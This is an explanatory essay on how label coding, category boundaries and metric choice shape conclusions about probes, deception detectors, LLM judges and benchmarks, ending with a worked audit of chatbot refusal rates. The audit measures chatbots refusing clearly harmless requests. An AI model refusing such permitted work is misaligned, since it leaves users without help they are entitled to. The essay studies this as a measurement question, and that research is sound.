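In Othello, the translation between colour and ownership labels depends on whose turn it is, but the information *conditional on the turn* is the same under either labelling. This conditional information is the average of the information on Black's turns and on White's turns, and neither can change because the renaming is one-to-one within each player's turns.

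Without that condition, the result can change. Take an occupied square, and assume that both owners and both turns are equally common and independent of each other:

| What the activations contain | Information about ownership | Information about colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership only | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Ownership only, but the turn is known from elsewhere | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ownership and the turn | 1 bit | 1 bit |

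*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argued that probing should estimate mutual information. It also showed that the result may be disappointing, because processing can't add information, so a language model's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so they can't contain less either. Likewise, a list of Othello moves already determines who holds every square, so Othello-GPT's activations can't contain more information about the board than the list does.

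In practice, researchers have to estimate mutual information with a probe, which gives only a lower bound:

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − average surprisal of the correct label according to the probe

Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. Even then, the estimates can be clearly wrong. The team compared BERT's activations with fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations reveal which word they belong to, so they can't contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors do. But for Turkish, the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower. Recoding the labels doesn't change the true mutual information, but an estimate of it still depends on what the probe can compute.

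### Usable information

An encrypted message contains the same information as the original text, but it is useless to a spy without the key or unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use an example like this to motivate a different measure. They fix a set V of predictors that the observer is allowed to use, and define the usable information as

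I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in V can reach without seeing the activations, and H_V(Y | h) is the lowest that any can reach with them. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the difference is the information about Y that a linear probe can extract from the activations.

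Computation can increase usable information, for instance by decrypting the message. Usable information therefore better describes what Othello-GPT did, since the network turned a list of moves into a form that can be read with a weighted sum. *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a 2026 paper that applies the measure, calls it "observer-relative".

A measure that depends on the observer also depends on how the labels are coded. If the activations contain both ownership and the turn, a linear probe can extract 1 bit about ownership but nothing about colour. All four combinations of ownership and turn are equally common, so any weight the probe puts on either input raises its loss in some cases by at least as much as it lowers it in others, and it does best by predicting 50% every time.

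Usable information stays the same under a recoding if, for every probe in the set, the set also contains that probe with its outputs recoded. Linear classifiers meet this condition when the recoding swaps two class names everywhere, but not when the swap depends on the turn.

More complex probes help only up to a point. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) tested whether probes could detect if two yes-or-no features in a 64-dimensional space matched. Linear probes were right 50.1% of the time, while quadratic probes, which can multiply two activations, were right 100% of the time. But a label that already needs a quadratic probe may need a cubic one after being multiplied by the turn. In another of the paper's tests, which used artificial labels requiring probes of degree 2 to 8, probes one degree too low stayed at chance.

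Linear probes are stable under certain changes to the activations. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models always give the same output scores, under mild assumptions their final-layer activations differ only by a linear map and a shift, so a linear probe for one can be converted exactly into a linear probe for the other. This is a good reason to use linear probes, but it does not make their results stable when the labels change.

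Safety datasets have the same structure as Othello. If the harm label is known, "refused" and "responded wrongly" are recodings of each other, since refusing is wrong for harmless requests and right for harmful ones. Lee and Kondor trained a linear and a quadratic detector to identify wrong responses from two scores, one for the risk in the prompt and one for refusal. The linear detector had an AUROC of 0.906 and the quadratic one 0.974. The linear detector probably scored this high because the four combinations of harm and refusal were not equally common.

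### What common statistics ignore

The Pearson correlation between labels y and predictions x is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Replacing every label y with ay + c leaves r unchanged when a is positive and reverses its sign when a is negative. The constant c has no effect because the formula uses only distances from the average, and a positive a cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator.

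Taking the logarithm of the labels can change their Pearson correlation with a model's predictions. If a model predicts 1, 2 and 3 for items labelled 1, 10 and 100, the correlation is 0.90 with the labels and 1 with their logarithms. Rank correlation is 1 in both cases, because it uses only the numbers' ranks, which an increasing transformation doesn't change.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. It is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher, with ties counted as half. If all the scores are above zero, squaring them or taking their logarithms doesn't change it. Swapping the names of the two classes reverses which pairs count as correctly ranked, apart from ties, so the new AUROC is 1 minus the old one.

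| Measure | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | New zero, new unit |
| Rank correlation | Any increasing transformation of labels or predictions |
| AUROC | Any increasing transformation of the detector's scores |
| Mutual information | Any one-to-one recoding |

Pearson correlation thus suits what Stevens called an interval scale, rank correlation an ordinal scale, and mutual information a nominal scale. Usable information can be more sensitive to recoding than any of these. In one special case that Xu and colleagues describe, where the predictors are linear and assume errors of a fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of the labels. Switching the labels from metres to centimetres would then multiply usable information by 10,000 but leave R² unchanged.

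Where the line between labels is drawn can change all four measures. Suppose a detector scores four replies 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The first is clearly deceptive, the second and fourth are honest, and the third is a false statement in a role-play.

| Measure | Role-play counts as deceptive | Role-play counts as honest |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.77 |

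No formula could avoid this, because the two columns answer different questions about the same detector.

### Would some coding always fit?

If linear probes depend on the coding, researchers may keep trying new labels until a probe works. The main objection to this is that nearly any labels will work with enough activations. Three points on a sheet of paper that don't lie on a line can be labelled yes or no in 8 ways, and a straight line can separate the two classes every time. For the four corners of a square, a line can separate the classes in 14 of the 16 labellings. In the other two, diagonally opposite corners match and adjacent corners differ, like the colours of the four starting discs in Othello.

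A linear probe on d activations has d weights and a constant, so it can fit any labels on up to d + 1 items unless some items are redundant. Language models have thousands of activations per layer. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that a linear classifier could perfectly separate 17 parts of speech in the training data for four of the five representations they tested. They warn that perfect separation doesn't mean the task is easy.

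Testing the probe on new items removes most of the problem, because the probe can't generalise from labels assigned at random to each item. But if a researcher uses the same test items to choose between codings, some can pass by luck. A coding unrelated to the activations has about a 1% chance of getting at least 9 of 10 test items right. With 100 such codings, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will.

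New items also don't help if the probe has already seen the words in them. A probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun without the activations containing any grammar. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word a random part of speech, the same one in every sentence, and trained the probe on these labels as well. The probe can get these labels right only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

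| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Real parts of speech | Random ones | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe's slightly higher accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 to 31.4).

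The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as an answer to this worry about probe accuracy, but the tasks have critics. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is a large part of learning a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probe read a network with random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity, so the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity.

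The general objection is weak against the ownership labels in Othello. The probe used only 512 activations and had to work on unfamiliar games, and the same one-line rule labelled every square. A rule invented to fit the activations would probably be much longer.

### Do language models represent every XOR?

A linear probe can favour one coding over another only if the model doesn't represent both linearly. In Othello, a disc is white if exactly one of these is true: it belongs to the player about to move, or Black is about to move. This relation is called XOR, or "exclusive or". If networks had a linear direction for the XOR of any two features they represent, linear probes would read colour as easily as ownership, and the choice of labels would hardly matter.

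Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features (whether exactly one of them is present), even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks thought the idea absurd and set out to refute it in the online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Marks took 3,000 statements about cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks then trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. One probe was trained to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. It was nearly perfect on held-out statements, as were the probes for the other XORs, and Marks accepted that Shah was right.

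The number of dimensions doesn't explain the probe's high scores. Marks trained on 2,400 statements with 5,120 activations each, so the probe could have fitted any labels in training, but with random labels its accuracy on held-out statements would have been at chance. Marks's data split had a flaw. If exactly half the statements about India are true and most of the true ones are in the training set, most of the India statements in the test set will be false. But this lowers accuracy, so it can't explain the high scores either.

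Marks also repeated the test after shuffling the network's weights. The probe could still detect "Alice" and "not", but its accuracy on their XOR was no better than 75%, which a weighted sum of the two can reach by being right in three of the four cases. The XOR was therefore readable because of training, not simply because of the network's size.

Others had less success. A commenter who used a different model and Amazon reviews reported over 90% accuracy for the two separate features but at most 75% for their XOR, and called the result preliminary. Another found that XOR accuracy in the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. Othello-GPT is also an exception, since linear probes read its disc colours barely better than chance.

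Part of the disagreement is about what "linearly represented" means. Marks counted a feature as linearly represented if a linear probe could read it, whether or not the model used it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing a feature as a direction from making it accessible to a linear probe. The XOR of two features could be readable as a by-product of how the model encodes the two features. For example, if some of the same attention heads help detect both "Alice" and "not", the model may encode each word slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference.

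Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, provides a small example of how this could work. Newgas trained a toy network to compute the AND of many pairs of inputs, and its neurons fell into four groups for any given pair. Leaving out noise and multiplying by 20, their responses are:

| First input | Second input | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
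| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although the network learned only AND, a weighted sum of the groups also gives the XOR:

XOR = (B + C − 2D) / 3

Reading the first input takes smaller weights:

first input = (3A + 2B − 3C − 2D) / 15

The squared weights add up to 0.67 for the XOR and 0.12 for the first input. A probe that penalises large weights will therefore learn the first input rather than the XOR whenever both fit its training labels.

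This would help explain why linear probes often work on new kinds of data. Suppose a model represents a feature a with strength 1 and its XOR with some feature b with strength s, in perpendicular directions. If b never varies in the training data, the two are indistinguishable and a mass-mean probe learns a mixture of both. In training, the probe's score is a × (1 + s²). When b takes its other value, the XOR reverses and the score becomes

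a × (1 − s²)

At s = 1 the probe would be useless on the new data. At s = 0.3 the score would fall from 1.09a to 0.91a, so the probe would keep about 83% of its signal. The XORs do seem fainter in Marks's data. "Alice" and "not" appeared among the first three principal components, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

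The evidence supports a modest version of Shah's claim, that some trained language models make XORs of simple features readable but represent them more weakly than the features themselves. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that showing one feature to be linear doesn't show that another is. A high score under one coding is weak evidence that the model favours that coding if nobody has tried the others. A gap between codings as wide as the one in Othello is better evidence.

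### What an invariant measure can hide

A measure that stays the same when a rating scale's zero point or unit changes can't detect mistakes in either. For instance, correlation can't show that a judge's ratings are all two points too high, but a measure of absolute agreement can.

A deception detector that scores every honest reply 0.90 and every deceptive one 0.95 has an AUROC of 1. It works well for someone who wants to read the most suspicious replies first, but a company that blocks replies scoring above 0.5 would block all of them.

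Mutual information is unaffected by the most kinds of recoding, so it also hides the most differences between models. A lie detector that is always wrong gets the same score as one that is always right, because someone who knew which detector they had could work out the truth from either.

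## How should a study test whether its conclusion depends on a convention?

An invariant measure protects a conclusion only against recodings. To find out whether a category boundary or a rating scale matters, researchers have to change it and look at the results again. Most studies rest on several conventions at once, so it helps to work in a fixed order:

1. Write the conclusion as a sentence that could be false, such as "model A refuses less often than model B".
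2. List the conventions behind it, from the definition of the labels to the formula for the score.
3. Mark each one as a recoding, a boundary choice or a scale choice.
4. Choose the defensible alternatives before seeing any results.
5. Repeat the analysis with every combination of alternatives, and at least once with nothing changed.
6. Report the range of results and say which choices move them most.

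The third step determines what a changed result would mean. If recoding the labels changes the conclusion, the conclusion was partly about the form of the labels, as with the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly. If the choice of boundary changes the conclusion, it may still be sound, but the study must state which boundary it used. Testing a choice of scale requires new ratings if the raters saw the scale.

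The fourth step matters because anyone who has already seen the results can pick the alternatives that agree with them.

### One dataset or 120

Psychologists call this kind of test a multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) demonstrated it on a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who had asked 275 women about their religious beliefs, relationships and menstrual cycles. Durante and colleagues reported that single women were less religious on fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious on those days. The p-value was 0.012, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If there were no real effect, a pattern at least this strong would appear about 1.2% of the time.

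Durante and colleagues first had to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. They counted women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, but could also have counted them as being in a relationship or left them out.

Steegen and colleagues took the alternatives from Durante's own publications where they could. The options gave

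5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180

combinations, of which 60 combined inconsistent ways of measuring cycle length. Of the remaining 120 datasets, only 7 gave a significant result. If there were no effect, one would expect about 6, so the original finding has very little support. (The 120 datasets contain mostly the same women, so the number could easily have been higher or lower by chance.)

The number of combinations grows quickly with each added choice, so *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, allows researchers to run a sample of them instead of all.

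### Eight versions of one judge

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran a similar analysis on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two replies to a prompt is better. The 500 prompts and the replies from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini stayed the same. GPT-4.1 judged the replies under eight sets of instructions, which combined three choices: whether accuracy came before the other criteria, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict, and whether the instructions described the task as coding assistance. A score of 50 means the two models are level, and a higher score favours GPT-4.1 mini.

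Yorke also repeated every set of instructions unchanged. With the standard instructions, the score moved by only about one point between runs, but 21.2% of the prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss, even with the judge's randomness setting at zero. Some of the changes that seem to come from new instructions would therefore have happened anyway. To allow for this, Yorke subtracted the average share of outcomes that changed when each of the two versions was rerun. For the instructions that put accuracy first, this gives

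26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2 = 6.7 percentage points

| Change to the standard instructions | Score | Outcomes that changed | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.45 | 21.2% | |
| Coding description added | 53.87 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | 52.96 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict without reasoning | 49.36 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

GPT-4.1 mini scored between 52.96 and 53.87 under the four versions with reasoning, and between 49.36 and 49.92 under the four without. The conclusion that it beats o3-mini therefore holds when the criteria change, but only if the judge reasons first. The main difference is that the judge calls more ties without reasoning, 43.5% instead of 18.5%.

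Verdicts on single prompts are much less stable than the overall score. Only 26.4% of the prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs. This hardly matters for comparing two models, but it does matter if someone uses the individual verdicts as training labels.

AI agents have made such analyses cheaper to run. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents reanalyse published studies and count a conclusion as surviving if the effect keeps its direction and stays significant. They also calculate how much each choice affects the survival rate. For the choices that lower it most, another agent looks up what the original researchers wrote about them and reruns any robustness check the researchers claimed to have passed. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed a study that used language models to classify texts, and found that switching models can change the estimates. *Many AI Analysts,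 One Dataset* (2026) describes a related approach, in which several analysts get the same data and question and make their own choices.

### Can poor alternatives dilute a sound result?

Yorke's instructions without reasoning also left out the standard steps of writing a reference answer and looking for errors. One could object that these instructions simply make GPT-4.1 a worse judge, so its verdicts shouldn't count against the original result.

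*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) makes this objection to the method in general. Suppose a study involves five choices with two options each, and one option for each choice is better justified. Only one of the 32 combinations, or 3%, uses the better option every time. With three options each, it is one in 243, or 0.4%. The poor analyses could hide a real effect, and their number would make the negative result look authoritative.

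Del Giudice and Gangestad give the example of a study of teenagers' well-being that used more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. They estimate that a single question from one 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the whole questionnaire. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is signal rather than noise. Any effect would look weaker with measures this unreliable.

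Researchers should first consider whether any of the possible conventions is better than the others. If the conventions are equivalent, the analysis should include all of them. If one is better for a stated reason, researchers should use that one. If nobody knows whether one is better, they can still run the alternatives but should treat the results as exploratory.

Differences between labels can be sorted into errors and alternative conventions. A study should correct errors, such as wrong arithmetic in an answer key, before the analysis starts. Drawing a label's boundaries differently often means answering a different question, which is a reason to report the results for each boundary separately instead of averaging them.

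The objection is strongest against summaries such as "the result held in 50% of analyses". If a result holds under one of two definitions of refusal, it holds in 50% of analyses. Adding two more variants of the other definition lowers this to 25%, although the models' replies are the same. The objection is much weaker against a report that names the choice the result depends on. Readers of Yorke's table, for example, can decide whether a judge that doesn't reason is worth considering.

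### What does a probe have to beat?

A probe's score also depends on the baseline for comparison. An accuracy of 74% sounds respectable until someone shows that a much simpler method reaches 80%. Garg therefore proposes two reference points. The floor is the best score reachable from a stated set of simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best score the full input allows. A probe's place between them is

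normalized score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A result of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and 1 means it recovers everything the input allows. Control tasks instead check how much a probe can memorise.

For Othello-GPT, the floor is the score of Garg's predictor that ignores flips, and the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. With the two sets of labels, the linear probe gets

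black/white/empty: (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

mine/yours/empty: (0.99 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.95

The second figure is 0.92 before rounding. The probe's score with colour labels is no evidence that the model tracks flips, but with ownership labels the probe recovers nearly all the information that the flips add.

The floor is itself a choice, so Garg tried three, each with more features than the one before:

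| Features behind the floor | Floor, colour / ownership | Normalized score, colour | Normalized score, ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Also the most recent moves | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Also who played on the square, and when | 0.80 / 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

A researcher who used only the first floor would conclude that the colour probe recovers a third of the headroom. The ownership score is high with all three floors. The third floor best tests whether the model computes flips, because it includes everything about a square except its flips. Garg fitted these floors with nonlinear methods, which could put a linear probe at a disadvantage, but even a linear version of the third floor scores 0.76 with colour labels.

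Garg also reanalysed Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and dates. Here the floor comes from counting short sequences of letters in each name. These can reveal a lot, since one name given to the model, "Iowa's Dallas County", includes the state. The table shows R² for Llama-2-70B.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
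| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The worldwide and national results hold up well, since the spelling of the names explains only part of them. The New York score is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), so it is no evidence that the model has a map of the city. Normalizing also changes which probe scores highest, from worldwide places to release dates.

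These normalized scores are approximate. A place's name doesn't determine its coordinates, so Garg couldn't calculate the ceiling and instead set it to 1. If the true ceiling is lower, the positive scores in the table are too low. A better method of reading the spelling would raise the floor and lower those scores.

**Number comparisons.** Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets include statements of the form "x is larger than y". If all the numbers are below 100, a sentence that begins with "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost certain to be true. The wording alone gives an accuracy of 0.99 on these statements and 0.97 on the "smaller than" ones, so a probe trained and tested on them shows very little. But when the training data are number comparisons and the test data are Spanish translations, the floor drops to 0.49, while the published probes reach 0.97. The normalized score is then

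(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

which is good evidence that the probe has found something more general than wording.

The formula can also mislead when a floor is well below chance. When Garg trained the floor on "larger than" and tested it on "smaller than", every cue reversed and the floor's accuracy was 0.00. The probe for Llama-2-70B scored 0.55, barely above chance, but under the formula it would cover more than half the headroom. Garg therefore compares the raw scores in such cases.

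Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only the conversations' text was 92% to 98% accurate. Language models had written these conversations while role-playing users with a given attribute, so the text reveals the attribute. As Garg notes, the scores can't establish whether the model represents its users.

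### Items with more than one acceptable label

Normalizing a score still assumes that each item has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which a single rater would accept several labels, perhaps because "toxic" has no exact definition or because the context is missing. They compare forced choice, where raters pick one label, with response sets, where raters mark every label they find reasonable.

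Suppose 100 raters have to choose whether a comment is toxic, and 40 say yes. Very different opinions could lie behind this result:

| What raters find reasonable | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 40 | 20 |
| Only "not toxic" | 60 | 30 |
| Both | 0 | 50 |
| **Choose "toxic" if forced** | 40 | 40 |
| **Would accept "toxic"** | 40 | 70 |

In the second case, 20 of the 50 undecided raters choose "toxic" when forced to pick one label. If a website removes any comment that at least half of the raters could call toxic, it should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions specify what to do when both labels fit, for example by offering a clearly defined "maybe".

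This can affect which AI model researchers select as a judge. They usually prefer the model that agrees most often with people's forced choices, but a model may resolve undecided cases differently from people. On the Civil Comments data, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight models by forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. By response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. In the published version, with 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse.

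The raters who labelled these datasets had given only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated their response sets. They assumed that some raters who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and varied this share over the range they had measured in the models. The study therefore shows how badly forced choices can mislead researchers, but not how often they do in practice. Researchers could find out by asking raters for both a forced choice and a response set. In the simulations, collecting both for 100 items was enough to select judges almost as good as those selected with full response sets.

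### What do interventions add to a probe score?

Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses what a probe can read, however good the labels and the floor are. For example, the words of a conversation predict the user's age as accurately as the probe does, so a high score can't show that the model keeps track of age. If pushing the activations along the probe's direction for "older" made the model reply as it does to older users, that would be a kind of evidence no text classifier could provide. Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for steering. All of these were less accurate than Garg's text classifier, but that is weak evidence about whether steering with them works.

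A study that uses interventions still needs the other checks. In Othello, steering worked with both sets of labels, so it couldn't show which set fits the model better. The definition of a successful intervention is also a convention, so it belongs on the list of conventions to vary. In the experiments on numbers, for example, one team accepted any larger answer and another required a change in one specific digit.

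### A worked audit

Suppose a study compares how often three chatbots refuse harmless requests: the old and new versions of one company's model, and a rival. It uses 100 requests that nearly everyone considers harmless and 100 requests for legal or medical advice, which some policies restrict. The researchers want to test two conclusions:

- The new version refuses less often than the old one.
- The new version refuses less often than the rival.

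Annotators sort the replies into four groups. The first number in each cell is for the clearly harmless requests, and the second is for the requests for advice.

| Reply | Old version | New version | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 30 + 40 | 8 + 12 | 14 + 20 |
| Partial refusal | 10 + 10 | 8 + 12 | 4 + 8 |
| Offers something else without saying no | 5 + 10 | 12 + 20 | 4 + 8 |
| Full answer | 55 + 40 | 72 + 56 | 78 + 64 |

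Before calculating any rates, the researchers list four conventions. The first is whether to report the share of requests refused or the share not refused. This is a recoding, which reverses the sign of every gap but can't change which model refuses more, so they don't need to test it. The second is the weight of a partial refusal, a scale choice for which they allow 0, 0.5 and 1. The last two are boundary choices about whether an offer of something else counts as a refusal and whether requests for advice belong in the set of harmless requests.

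They also consider counting every reply that begins with "I'm sorry" as a refusal, but reject this because it would mislabel sympathetic answers. That leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses, all of which they can run on the stored labels. The table shows the new version's refusal rate minus the other model's, in percentage points.

| Offers count as refusals | Weight of a partial refusal | Old version, clear requests | Old version, all requests | Rival, clear requests | Rival, all requests |
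|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | −22 | −25 | −6 | −7 |
| No | 0.5 | −23 | −25 | −4 | −5 |
| No | 1 | −24 | −25 | −2 | −3 |
| Yes | 0 | −15 | −16.5 | +2 | +3 |
| Yes | 0.5 | −16 | −16.5 | +4 | +5 |
| Yes | 1 | −17 | −16.5 | +6 | +7 |

Finally, the researchers collect and label new replies without changing anything, and find that the gaps move by up to 3 points. The first conclusion holds in all 12 analyses, with a gap of at least 15 points in each. The second holds in six of the 12. The weight of partial refusals and the set of requests change the size of the gap to the rival, but only the rule for offers changes its direction.

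The researchers can therefore report that the new version refuses less often than the old one, by 15 to 25 percentage points depending on the definition. They can't say in general whether it refuses less often than the rival, but they can say that it gives fewer full refusals and more often suggests an alternative.
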